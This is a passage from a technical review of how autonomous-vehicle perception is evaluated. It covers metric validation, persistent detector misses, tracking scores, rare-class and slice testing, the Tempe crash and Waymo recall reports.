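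On its own, the collision part of the PDM Score correlated much less strongly with the driving score, at 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it does little to distinguish them. SafeDrive had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. The sample is so small that removing SafeDrive alone raises the correlation to about 0.67.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the driving-score protocol reports speed separately, so the cause is uncertain. They found that driving scores vary by about 5 points between repeated runs of one system, and most of the published scores come from a single run.

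*iPad* (2025) compares systems that are much more alike, 20 saved training stages of a single driving network. Developers most often make this kind of comparison, between versions of one network. Stages with better open-loop scores for collisions and time to collision tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that this happens because recorded cars keep to their paths whatever the tested car does, while simulated cars react to it.

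Both studies measured general driving performance, not collisions alone, so a score that correlates weakly or negatively with that measure can still predict collisions.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, drove 82 variants of an end-to-end network over the same 36 routes that Schreier's group used. Two steering-error scores that had predicted success in simpler towns correlated with the driving score at 0.22 and 0.56. The PDM Score reached a correlation of at most about 0.61, compared with 0.90 in the study by Wang and colleagues. These two figures are different kinds of correlation, but the large gap suggests that how well a score predicts driving performance depends heavily on the systems tested and the simulator.

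Aich and colleagues got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the network was unsure of its answer. They measured this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and observing how much its output varied. The formula includes optimised weights, so the comparison is biased in its favour unless they chose those weights on other networks. In trials with a small remote-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, the plain error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one.

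### Large errors that do no harm on a runway

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) compares errors and failures image by image, instead of through averages, for a simulated light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees. A controller then turns the aircraft according to the sum $0.74p + 0.44\theta$.

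Under the formula, a large error can be harmless if another error cancels it. If the network overestimates the distance by 1 m and underestimates the heading error by 1.68°, the aircraft steers exactly as it should, but an accuracy score would count both errors.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the set of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. Simulating a million runs one by one would have taken about 70 days, so they trained a second network to approximate the set, which took about 15 hours in all. They compared the result with the usual shortcut, which labels an image as a failure if the first network's error exceeds a threshold.

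The two labels disagreed in both directions. From some starting points, the error was large but the controller corrected it over the following seconds. From others, the error was small at first but the aircraft still left the runway. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

At one starting point, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, so the aircraft taxied safely. Elsewhere, the centreline itself was too dark to see at night, and the aircraft failed only then.

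The evidence for the mismatch consists of maps and example paths for one environment, without a measure of how often the labels disagree. Some starting points lie so close to the edge that no steering could have saved the aircraft, so the network did not cause every failure with a small error. The finding still matters for detectors because it shows that a threshold on error size cannot replace a test of the whole system.

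### What an adequate validation would require

Detection scores should be validated against collisions that a detector could have prevented. The driving score mixes crashes with progress, and a plain collision count includes crashes that no detector could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which compares perception systems in CARLA, excludes side and rear impacts, as well as collisions where the need to brake arose too late, meaning less than $v/6 + 0.4$ seconds before contact at a speed of $v$ metres per second (2.4 s at 12 m/s). It counts needless hard braking separately, so a system cannot improve its result by stopping for everything.

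Experiments also need enough crashes to tell the systems apart. In that experiment each system made 465 runs and had between two and eight preventable collisions. If the best and worst systems were equally safe, their ten collisions would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. The paper accordingly says that its experiment characterises braking behaviour and not driving safety. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 4,700 runs of each system. At two hours a run, as in the 36-route test, that is more than a year of computing per system on one graphics card.

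Staged emergencies produce more crashes per run, as the crossing pedestrian did in USC's tests, but the experimenters then have to weight each scene by how often it occurs in real use. Otherwise they validate the score on a different mix of dangers from the one vehicles actually face.

The test should use many separately trained detectors that are good enough to deploy, because developers choose between detectors of that kind. It could usefully report how often the vehicle using the better-scoring detector of a pair also crashes less. It should include AP and NDS and estimate the difference between how well the new score and these older ones predict collisions, since a high correlation means little if an older score has one too. Experimenters should fix any weights used in the scores in advance and calculate the scores on recordings separate from the test drives.

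They should also repeat the test with several planners, including the one in the vehicle. Simulated sensor data is cleaner than real data, so they need to repeat at least some of the staged scenes on a test track.

A score that passed all these tests would still be validated only for ranking detectors. To use it as evidence that a vehicle meets a collision limit, engineers would also need to know how its values correspond to collision rates near that limit, which none of these studies measured.

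## Single missed frames and persistent misses

Recall is the same whether a detector misses one vehicle for 16 seconds, as in the case described earlier, or misses many vehicles for one frame each. The danger depends on how long each run of misses lasts and how well the rest of the system compensates for it.

### How a tracker bridges gaps

Most driving systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which keeps an entry, called a track, for each object and estimates how the object is moving. For each new frame, the tracker predicts each object's current position from its last position and speed, matches the new boxes to these predictions, and corrects each track with its matching box. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a version that also keeps a probability that each object exists, which rises after a detection and falls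 after a miss.

A box that matches no existing track starts a new track. Many trackers confirm a new track with several detections before they report it to the planner, so that the car does not brake for a false alarm that lasts one frame. If confirmation requires three detections at ten frames a second, it takes at least 0.2 s after the first detection, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

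When a confirmed track gets no matching box, the tracker keeps it for a while and moves it along at its last known speed, which is called coasting. If a lead vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s² just as the detector loses it, the coasting track is 0.18 m too far ahead after 0.3 s, which hardly matters. After 0.9 s, it is 1.6 m too far ahead and 3.6 m/s too fast.

The tracker also has to delete old tracks, or the car would keep reacting to vehicles that have turned off the road. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, assume a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculate that five more misses, for a total of fourteen in a row, lead to a crash with a stopped car. Under these assumptions, a single miss does no harm.

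### Two detectors that each miss one frame in ten

Suppose detectors E and F both miss 10% of frames, and 14 consecutive misses cause a crash. E's misses are independent from frame to frame, while F's come in runs.

A two-state Markov chain is a simple model of such runs. In each frame the object is either found or missed, and the probability of its next state depends only on its present one. Let $m$ be the overall miss rate and $s$ the probability that an object missed in one frame is missed again in the next. The probability that a given window of $n$ frames contains only misses is

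$$P = m\,s^{\,n-1},$$

because the first frame must be a miss and each of the others must follow a miss.

Both detectors have a recall of 90%, but they differ in how likely they are to miss 14 frames in a row. For E, $s$ equals the miss rate, 0.1, so the probability is 0.1¹⁴, or 10⁻¹⁴. If $s$ is 0.9 for F, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%. F loses a detected object only about once in 90 frames, but then misses it for ten frames on average. An encounter contains many possible 14-frame windows, so the probability of at least one run of 14 misses is higher. Over 100 frames, or ten seconds, it is about 23% for F and less than one in a trillion for E.

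| Miss rate | Probability that a miss continues | Average run of misses | Probability that a given 14-frame window is all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.0012% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 frames | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.25% |

Reducing F's miss rate from 10% to 1% makes the fatal window ten times less likely, while reducing $s$ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes it about 2,000 times less likely without changing recall.

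### Why misses persist

It is a poor assumption that a neural network's misses in successive frames are independent, because the network produces similar outputs for similar images. A tenth of a second after a miss, the object has the same colour and shape, and a parked van that hid half of it usually still does. Motro and Ghosh show an example from the KITTI dataset in which a detector found a car for some time, missed it for three frames, then found it again. They attribute the misses to the car's distance and its black paint, which absorbs laser light.

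A tracker that assumes misses are independent drops a real object too early when the detector keeps missing it. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a car with a 0.999 probability of existence and a detector that misses 5% of the time. If the tracker assumes independent misses, three in a row have a probability of one in 8,000 for a real car, and the tracker lowers the car's probability of existence to 0.11. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, three in a row are far more likely for a real car, and the probability falls only to 0.875. Motro and Ghosh added a model of persistent misses to a tracker and report better tracking on KITTI with each of three detectors.

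False alarms persist too, which makes confirmation less effective. Suppose a roadside object produces a phantom in 5% of frames. If the phantoms are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in 8,000. If each phantom has a 0.9 probability of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.9², or about 4%.

The two-state chain probably still understates the longest runs, because it treats all objects alike. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how many frames a detector took to find each object in a set of everyday videos. If every object had the same probability of detection in each frame, longer waits would be steadily rarer. Most of the data fitted this pattern, but far more objects than expected had extremely long waits. A few such objects can account for most of the risk. If a detector never finds one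 object in 100 and misses the others independently in 9.1% of frames, its overall miss rate is 10%, and it has a 1% chance of missing an object throughout a given 14-frame window.

Faulty hardware can also make misses persist. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) changed single bits in the memory of detection networks. A bit flipped during one image removed up to about 90% of the correct detections from that image, but a tracker could bridge the gap. A bit stuck at 1 removed at most about 64%, but it is the more dangerous fault because the losses continued throughout a video sequence.

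The planner receives no warning when the detector misses an object. If misses persist over several frames, engineers might be able to provide a warning, provided that the network's internal signals change before or during the run of misses. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks these signals over several frames to predict current and imminent misses, and notes that earlier monitors for lidar detectors judged each frame separately.

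### Simulated driving with controlled gaps

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain to hide a vehicle from Apollo, an open-source driving system. The simulated car approached the vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. They varied the share of time Apollo received the vehicle's position and the average length of the gaps, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

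The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75% and then stopped improving. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even when Apollo received the vehicle's position only a small part of the time, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. This agrees with the Markov example, but the simulations tested only one driving system, which failed in another test with a pedestrian standing in the road even when perception was nearly perfect.

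In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated motorway driving and made the lead vehicle disappear from the following car's perception. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 s, the following car braked 0.6 s late on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when perception worked normally. The collisions happened after the lead vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and began assessing the danger again.

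The 0.4 s figure does not establish a general limit, because Ganiuly and colleagues give only one collision rate for all longer gaps. Their emergency brake also acted only when a collision was 1.2 s away, which left little time to recover. A car that kept a greater distance or braked earlier could probably tolerate a longer gap.

A long miss is not always very dangerous. In the analysis by Kaul and colleagues, one lead vehicle went undetected for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds, but the car could have avoided it with a gentle lane change. How long a miss can safely last depends on the distance to the object, its closing speed and whether the next lane is free.

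### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established from the car's recorded data that the perception system had detected her in time. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s).

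The software used an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where it would go. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using those past positions. An object of unknown class had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
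| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

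The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept enough history of her movement to predict her path. The car was about 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room.

Other failures contributed to the crash. The person responsible for supervising the car had been looking down until about a second before the impact. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

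A test of box positions alone would have found few misses in these 5.6 seconds. A test that also checked the class would have counted errors, since none of the recorded classifications was "pedestrian". It would have counted just as many if the software had called her a bicycle throughout, although that constant wrong label would have preserved her tracking history.

Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this failure in their simulator. Apollo received a crossing pedestrian's position in every frame, but in each frame it had a set probability of treating the pedestrian as a new object. Apollo became less safe as this probability rose. Near 0.5, it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. With the lead vehicle, frequent short interruptions had been easier to handle than rare long ones, because that vehicle was always in the car's path. Braking for a pedestrian who is still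 outside the path requires an estimate of which way they are moving.

### What tracking scores leave out

Tracking scores can count lost identities as well as missed boxes. The detection score MODA subtracts misses and false alarms per true object from 1, and multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) also subtracts identity switches. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives an object a different identity from the one it had when last found. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) argue in *HOTA* that MOTA puts too much weight on detection. Another score, IDF1, matches whole tracks, as *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains, and so favours consistent identities over complete detection.

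Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), which Luiten and colleagues proposed, is the geometric mean of two scores, averaged over a range of thresholds for matching boxes. The first score is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. The second measures, for each correct detection, how much the object's true track overlaps with the predicted track.

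The table shows five possible results for one pedestrian who is visible for 100 frames. The tracker places the box perfectly whenever it detects the pedestrian, and it raises no false alarms. The delay is the number of frames before the first detection.

| Result | MOTA | HOTA | Delay | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate single misses after the first detection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
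| Ten misses in a row halfway through, same identity afterwards | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten misses in a row halfway through, new identity afterwards | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0 | 10 |
| Misses in the first ten frames | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| No misses, but a new identity every ten frames | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

MOTA is almost the same in all five cases and is highest for the one that most resembles Tempe. HOTA falls sharply when the pedestrian's identity changes, so it would reveal a failure like the one in Tempe if every change of class created a new identity. But if the pedestrian keeps the same identity, neither score distinguishes ten scattered misses from ten in a row. Both scores also combine many tracks, so one badly tracked pedestrian among hundreds of well-tracked cars has little effect. Luiten and colleagues found that HOTA matched people's judgements of tracking quality better than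 MOTA and IDF1 did, but they did not test whether it predicts collisions.

The nuScenes tracking benchmark also reports the average longest gap and the average time before the tracker first picks up an object. Hoss (2023) notes in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* that the benchmark evaluates only two frames a second. A vehicle could therefore go undetected for 0.4 s, as in the motorway simulations, between two evaluated frames. Because the benchmark averages the longest gaps, one five-second gap among ten objects gives the same result as a half-second gap on each of them.

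### Detection delay and time-to-detect

*CaTDet* (2018) defines detection delay as the number of frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection, and compares detectors at the same precision. Mao and colleagues object that a detector can reach this precision with a lower confidence threshold if it becomes more confident about later frames. In their example, this reduces the measured delay from two frames to zero, although the early detections are unchanged.

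They instead fix the number of false alarms per true object at six levels from 0.1 to 3.2. At each level they count any delay over 30 frames as 30 and take the mean delay, $\bar{D}$. They convert it to a detection probability per frame, $p = 1/(\bar{D}+1)$, average $p$ over the six levels, and convert the average back into a delay. For example, if the mean delay is 4 frames at three levels and 9 at the other three, $p$ is 0.2 at the first three and 0.1 at the others. The average $p$ is 0.15, so the average delay is 1/0.15 − 1, or about 5.7 frames.

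Average delay captures errors that barely affect mean average precision (mAP). When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. When they raised the confidence of detections from the twentieth frame onwards, mAP rose to 0.70, but average delay barely changed, at 8.9 frames.

The average delay still hides the worst cases. Nine objects found at once and one found after 30 frames have the same mean delay as ten objects found after three frames each. Because the delay is capped at 30 frames, an object the detector never finds counts the same as one it finds after 30 frames. Gaps after the first detection do not count. Some of the six false-alarm levels are also irrelevant to cars, since a detector with 3.2 false alarms per real object would be unusable for driving.

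Time-to-detect gives the delay in seconds, so engineers can compare it with the time available. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the system has 0.75 s to detect them, confirm the track and start braking. At 22 m, it has only about 0.2 s. A delay of 0.5 s is short enough at 30 m but too long at 22 m, so an average delay cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time.

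The share of encounters in which the system reacts too late is more useful than the share of missed frames, because engineers can compare it directly with a perception budget of one failure in two million encounters. They must include computing time, which the nuScenes benchmark leaves out by dating detections to the moment the sensors recorded the data. They must also decide which event counts as detection. In the Tempe crash, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before it.

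## Rare objects and conditions that averages hide

A detector can react in time in almost every encounter and still fail in nearly all encounters of one rare kind. Evaluators look for such weaknesses by scoring the detector separately on slices, which are subsets of the data defined by a class, an attribute or a condition, such as children at night.

Suppose a slice holds 0.5% of the objects in a test set, and the detector misses 60% of them and 2% of all other objects. Out of 10,000 objects, it misses 30 of the 50 in the slice and 199 of the other 9,950, so its overall recall is 97.7%. Lowering the slice's miss rate to 2% would raise overall recall by only 0.3 points, to 98.0%. Developers could gain as much by lowering the miss rate on the other objects from 2% to 1.7% without improving the slice.

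With $w_j$ as the share of objects in slice $j$ and $m_j$ as its miss rate,

$$1-\text{recall}=\sum_j w_j m_j,$$

so a slice can never lower recall by more than its share. Even if the detector missed all 50 objects in the slice, its recall would be 97.5%.

A rare condition that barely changes an average can still break a limit on harmful events. Suppose the perception system may fail in at most one of every two million encounters. If the detector always failed in a kind of encounter that makes up one in a million, those failures alone would be twice the limit. A test set of 10,000 encounters would have a 1% chance of containing even one encounter of that kind.

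### Merged classes

Mean average precision (mAP) weights classes equally, so poor detection of a rare class lowers the score as much as poor detection of a common one, but only if the benchmark scores the rare class separately. The standard nuScenes benchmark scores ten classes. It leaves out strollers and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class, "pedestrian". Most of the people in this class are adults, so a detector can get a high pedestrian score however poorly it detects children.

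Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, trained and scored existing detectors on 18 separate nuScenes classes. The most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. The lidar detector CenterPoint, retrained without other changes, scored an average precision (AP) of 81.2 out of 100 on adults and 0.1 on both children and strollers.

They then improved the network and removed any lidar detection that had no camera detection nearby, because lidar alone produced many confident false alarms for rare classes. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) developed the method further in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* by projecting the lidar boxes onto the camera image and matching them with boxes from a separate image detector. If the two disagree about the class, the method uses the image detector's label. The current revision of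 their study, which compares detectors published up to 2026, has the highest scores in the table.

| Detector on nuScenes | Adult, strict | Child, strict | Child, partial credit | Stroller, strict | Stroller, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, plain retraining | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Camera filtering (2022) | 86.6 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 31.6 | 38.8 |
| Matching on the image (current) | 89.2 | 32.1 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 48.6 |

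Peri and colleagues report a strict score of 31.6 for strollers. When they allow partial credit, the scores are 16.9 for children and 38.8 for strollers. They introduced partial credit because mistaking a child for an adult is better than not detecting the child at all. Under the most generous version, which the table uses, the evaluator ignores a "child" box that lies on any other labelled object instead of counting it as a false alarm.

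The rule does not quite work as intended. It does not penalize a "child" box on an adult, but if the detector puts only an "adult" box on a child, the child still counts as a miss in the AP for children. So neither the strict nor the partial score shows how many children the detector failed to find under any label.

The newer method mostly improves labels and removes false alarms. It drops image detections that have no matching lidar box, so an object that the lidar detector misses stays missed. Ma and colleagues report that the combined detector found slightly fewer objects than CenterPoint alone at every level of visibility, including 83.2% against 84.1% of the most hidden objects and 95.9% against 96.2% of the most visible. A large rise in AP on a rare class therefore does not show that the detector misses fewer objects.

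Detectors still perform much worse on rare classes than on common ones. Ma and colleagues' detector has an mAP of 57.0 over all 18 classes, but 80.7 over the classes with more than 50,000 labelled objects and 29.2 over those with fewer than 5,000. They also retrained CCF, a 2026 detector, on all the classes, and it scored 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones.

Mean average precision (mAP) averages the scores for each class, so it can hide a trade-off between rare and common classes. Peri and colleagues trained one version of CenterPoint with extra copies of rare objects throughout, and another with the extra copies removed for the last few rounds of training. The two had almost the same mAP, 40.4 and 40.3, but the second was better on rare classes (7.4 against 4.3) and worse on common ones (73.8 against 77.1).

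### Children and adults, day and night

Ma and colleagues also split their scores by distance. Within 30 m of the car, their detector's AP was 90.2 for adults and 37.0 for children. Beyond 30 m, it was 63.9 for adults and 1.5 for children. A car at 15 m/s covers 30 m in two seconds, so a planner that gives children extra room would usually have two seconds or less to do so after the detector identifies a child. Ma and colleagues suggest that perspective is part of the cause, since a small child close to a camera looks much like a tall adult farther away.

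These figures show that detectors are poor at telling children from adults. They are weaker evidence that detectors overlook children, because a child mislabeled as an adult is still reported to the planner. But a wrong label can be dangerous if the software uses it to predict the person's path, as in the Tempe crash. Peri and colleagues did not study how rare-class detection affects planning. They note that an adult is usually pushing the stroller, although a stroller can also stand unattended.

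The drop in MEGVII's mAP at night, described earlier, does not show whether children were detected less well than adults in the dark, because the score used the merged pedestrian class. "Night" may also be too coarse a slice, because darkness can remove failures as well as cause them, as it did on the simulated runway.

### Rare examples within one class

Scores for each class can still hide poor performance on rare objects that share a label with common ones. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, studied the class "vehicle" in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of recorded drives. A detector trained on all the labels had an average precision (AP) of 0.895 on vehicles overall. Its AP was 0.900 on vehicles between 3 and 7 m long, which make up about 96% of the class, and 0.602 on longer ones.

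Part of this gap may come from the matching rule. Jiang and colleagues required an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 for a match. A box around only the rear 7 m of a 16 m lorry has an IoU of at most 0.44, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though it would give a car following the lorry the information it needs to brake.

Length is easy to check, but most unusual vehicles have no label that marks them as unusual. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated rarity from the numbers that the detector's network uses to describe each detected object. They trained a second model, a normalizing flow, to estimate how densely the training examples cluster around those values, and treated objects in sparse regions as rare. Recall fell steadily as objects became rarer by this measure. The rarest included oversized trucks, a motorcycle under a trailer and some boxes that people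 had drawn wrongly.

One study used a measure of rarity to choose which objects people should label next. Vehicles longer than 7 m made up 30.6% of the vehicles chosen this way, compared with 2.6% of those chosen at random. One detector used 10% of the labelled recordings plus a selected 6% of the remaining vehicles, and an automatic system labelled the other vehicles. This detector did about as well as one trained on every label, for both ordinary and long vehicles.

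Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A detector does badly on a rare object because its training data contain few similar examples, and adding more helps. More examples do not help much with a hard object, such as a car almost hidden behind another, because the sensors capture too little information about it. When the researchers chose to label the objects on which the detector had made its worst errors, performance on long vehicles did not improve, because most of the labelled objects were hard.

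That is a good reason to leave hard objects out of a labelling budget, but not out of a safety assessment, because a pedestrian behind a van is as vulnerable as one in an unusual costume. For objects that are hard to detect, developers need another sensor or a lower vehicle speed.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

The clearest evidence that an average can hide failures on a dangerous subgroup comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how well networks that read X-rays performed on subgroups that the original labels did not separate. They call this problem hidden stratification.

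One network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that were cervical and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. By these figures, the cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but about seven of the twelve misses.

A second network detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.87. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the positive images in the test set contained one. The area was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, apparently because the network had learned to recognise the tube. The overall figure mostly reflected treated patients and hid the network's weaker performance on untreated ones, who are the patients in danger.

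A car's pedestrian detector could learn a similar shortcut, such as recognising pedestrians partly from the crossing they stand on. If most pedestrians in the test set were on crossings, recall would be high even though the detector might be much worse at finding someone who steps out between parked cars.

### Finding slices without labels

Evaluators can ask experts to list the important subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the weaknesses on hip fractures this way. However, the list includes only the subgroups the experts think of, and a new treatment or kind of vehicle can make it outdated.

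An expert can also look for patterns in the network's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. This takes less labelling, but the expert can easily miss a subgroup that produces only a few errors.

Slice-discovery methods automate part of this search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple one. They grouped all the images of one class into two to five clusters by their values in the network's last layer and compared the clusters' error rates. A person then has to look at the clusters and work out what the images in each have in common.

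On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that anyone comparing the two would probably notice. The method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Images with degenerative joint disease had an area under the curve of 0.76, against 0.91 for the whole set, but they made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. The method also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it could not have isolated either of the weak groups of hip fractures.

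Newer methods group the images in more sophisticated ways but still rely on the network's internal numbers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation that does not help with the task, so the cause of a failure may leave little trace in those numbers. If a camera's settings make some images harder to read, but the network does not represent the settings, the failures will be scattered over many clusters. Dividing the data by recorded attributes works only for causes that somebody wrote down. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), those attributes also often do not correspond to the failures that matter to patients.

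Object detectors pose another problem because they produce no box for an object they miss, so the object is absent from the list of detections to be clustered. Jiang and colleagues searched unlabelled recordings using the detector's own boxes, so they could find vehicles that it had detected with difficulty but not vehicles that it had never detected. In a labelled test set, an evaluator can instead read the network's internal numbers at the object's true position, so complete misses can be clustered too.

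Slice discovery is therefore useful for suggesting where to look. If it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Four robotaxi recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the US regulator NHTSA. Waymo's reports describe rare situations that have caused trouble on real roads. The descriptions are Waymo's own account of its faults.

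| Situation | Vehicles | Events in the report | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Detection or response |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Behaviour |
| Flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | One car entered flood water | Behaviour |
| Construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | At least 13 entries into closed areas | Recognition, priorities or both |

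Two accounts of the barrier recall leave open whether the fault was in detection or in the software's response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded, and gives no further cause. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the fault as one of "detection and avoidance". The recall looks most like a detection failure, because a chain across a driveway is thin, so it covers few pixels and returns few laser pulses.

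In the school bus recall, cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes a rule against getting in the way of buses. After an August 2025 update changed how it predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus. The fault was in the cars' behaviour, so a detector's score on school buses would have been the same before and after the update. Only a test of the whole vehicle in this situation, repeated for each software release, would have revealed the fault.

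Waymo finished installing a fix for school bus safety violations in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the installation, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later violations, so the explanation in the recall report may be incomplete.

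NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it on a road with a 40 mph limit.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them. In May, seven near San Francisco drove between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car can detect every cone and still fail to recognise that the lane is closed, so high recall on traffic cones would not rule out this failure. Waymo updated the software in June but filed another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual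 traffic control*.

None of the four recalls clearly resulted from a detection failure alone. They also do not provide a failure rate, because the reports do not state how many gates, buses or closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

### Choosing which slices to test

One objection to testing on slices is that there is no natural place to stop dividing the data. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as night, rain, child and partly hidden, give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Every detector does badly on some of them. If any set of objects can count as a slice, the objects a detector missed form a slice with a miss rate of 100%.

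Chance alone also makes some slices look bad. If a detector misses 2% of objects everywhere and an evaluator checks 1,000 separate slices of 100 objects each, about 15 slices will show a miss rate of 6% or more. Those slices have no real weakness for developers to repair, so an evaluator who finds a weak slice by searching needs to confirm it on new data.

The objection is sound when engineers search for bad slices and treat each one as a defect. It is weaker when they choose the slices before seeing the results and have a reason for each, such as how often the vehicle meets the slice in use (exposure), how much harm a failure would do (severity), or whether a known physical cause makes failure likely.

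Exposure and severity together limit how much risk a slice can carry. If the vehicle has $\lambda$ encounters per hour, a share $w_j$ of them belong to slice $j$, the detector fails in a share $m_j$ of those, and each failure does harm $h_j$ on average, then the slice's harm per hour is $\lambda w_j m_j h_j$. This cannot exceed $\lambda w_j h_j$, the value if the detector fails every time, and engineers can calculate that limit before testing the detector.

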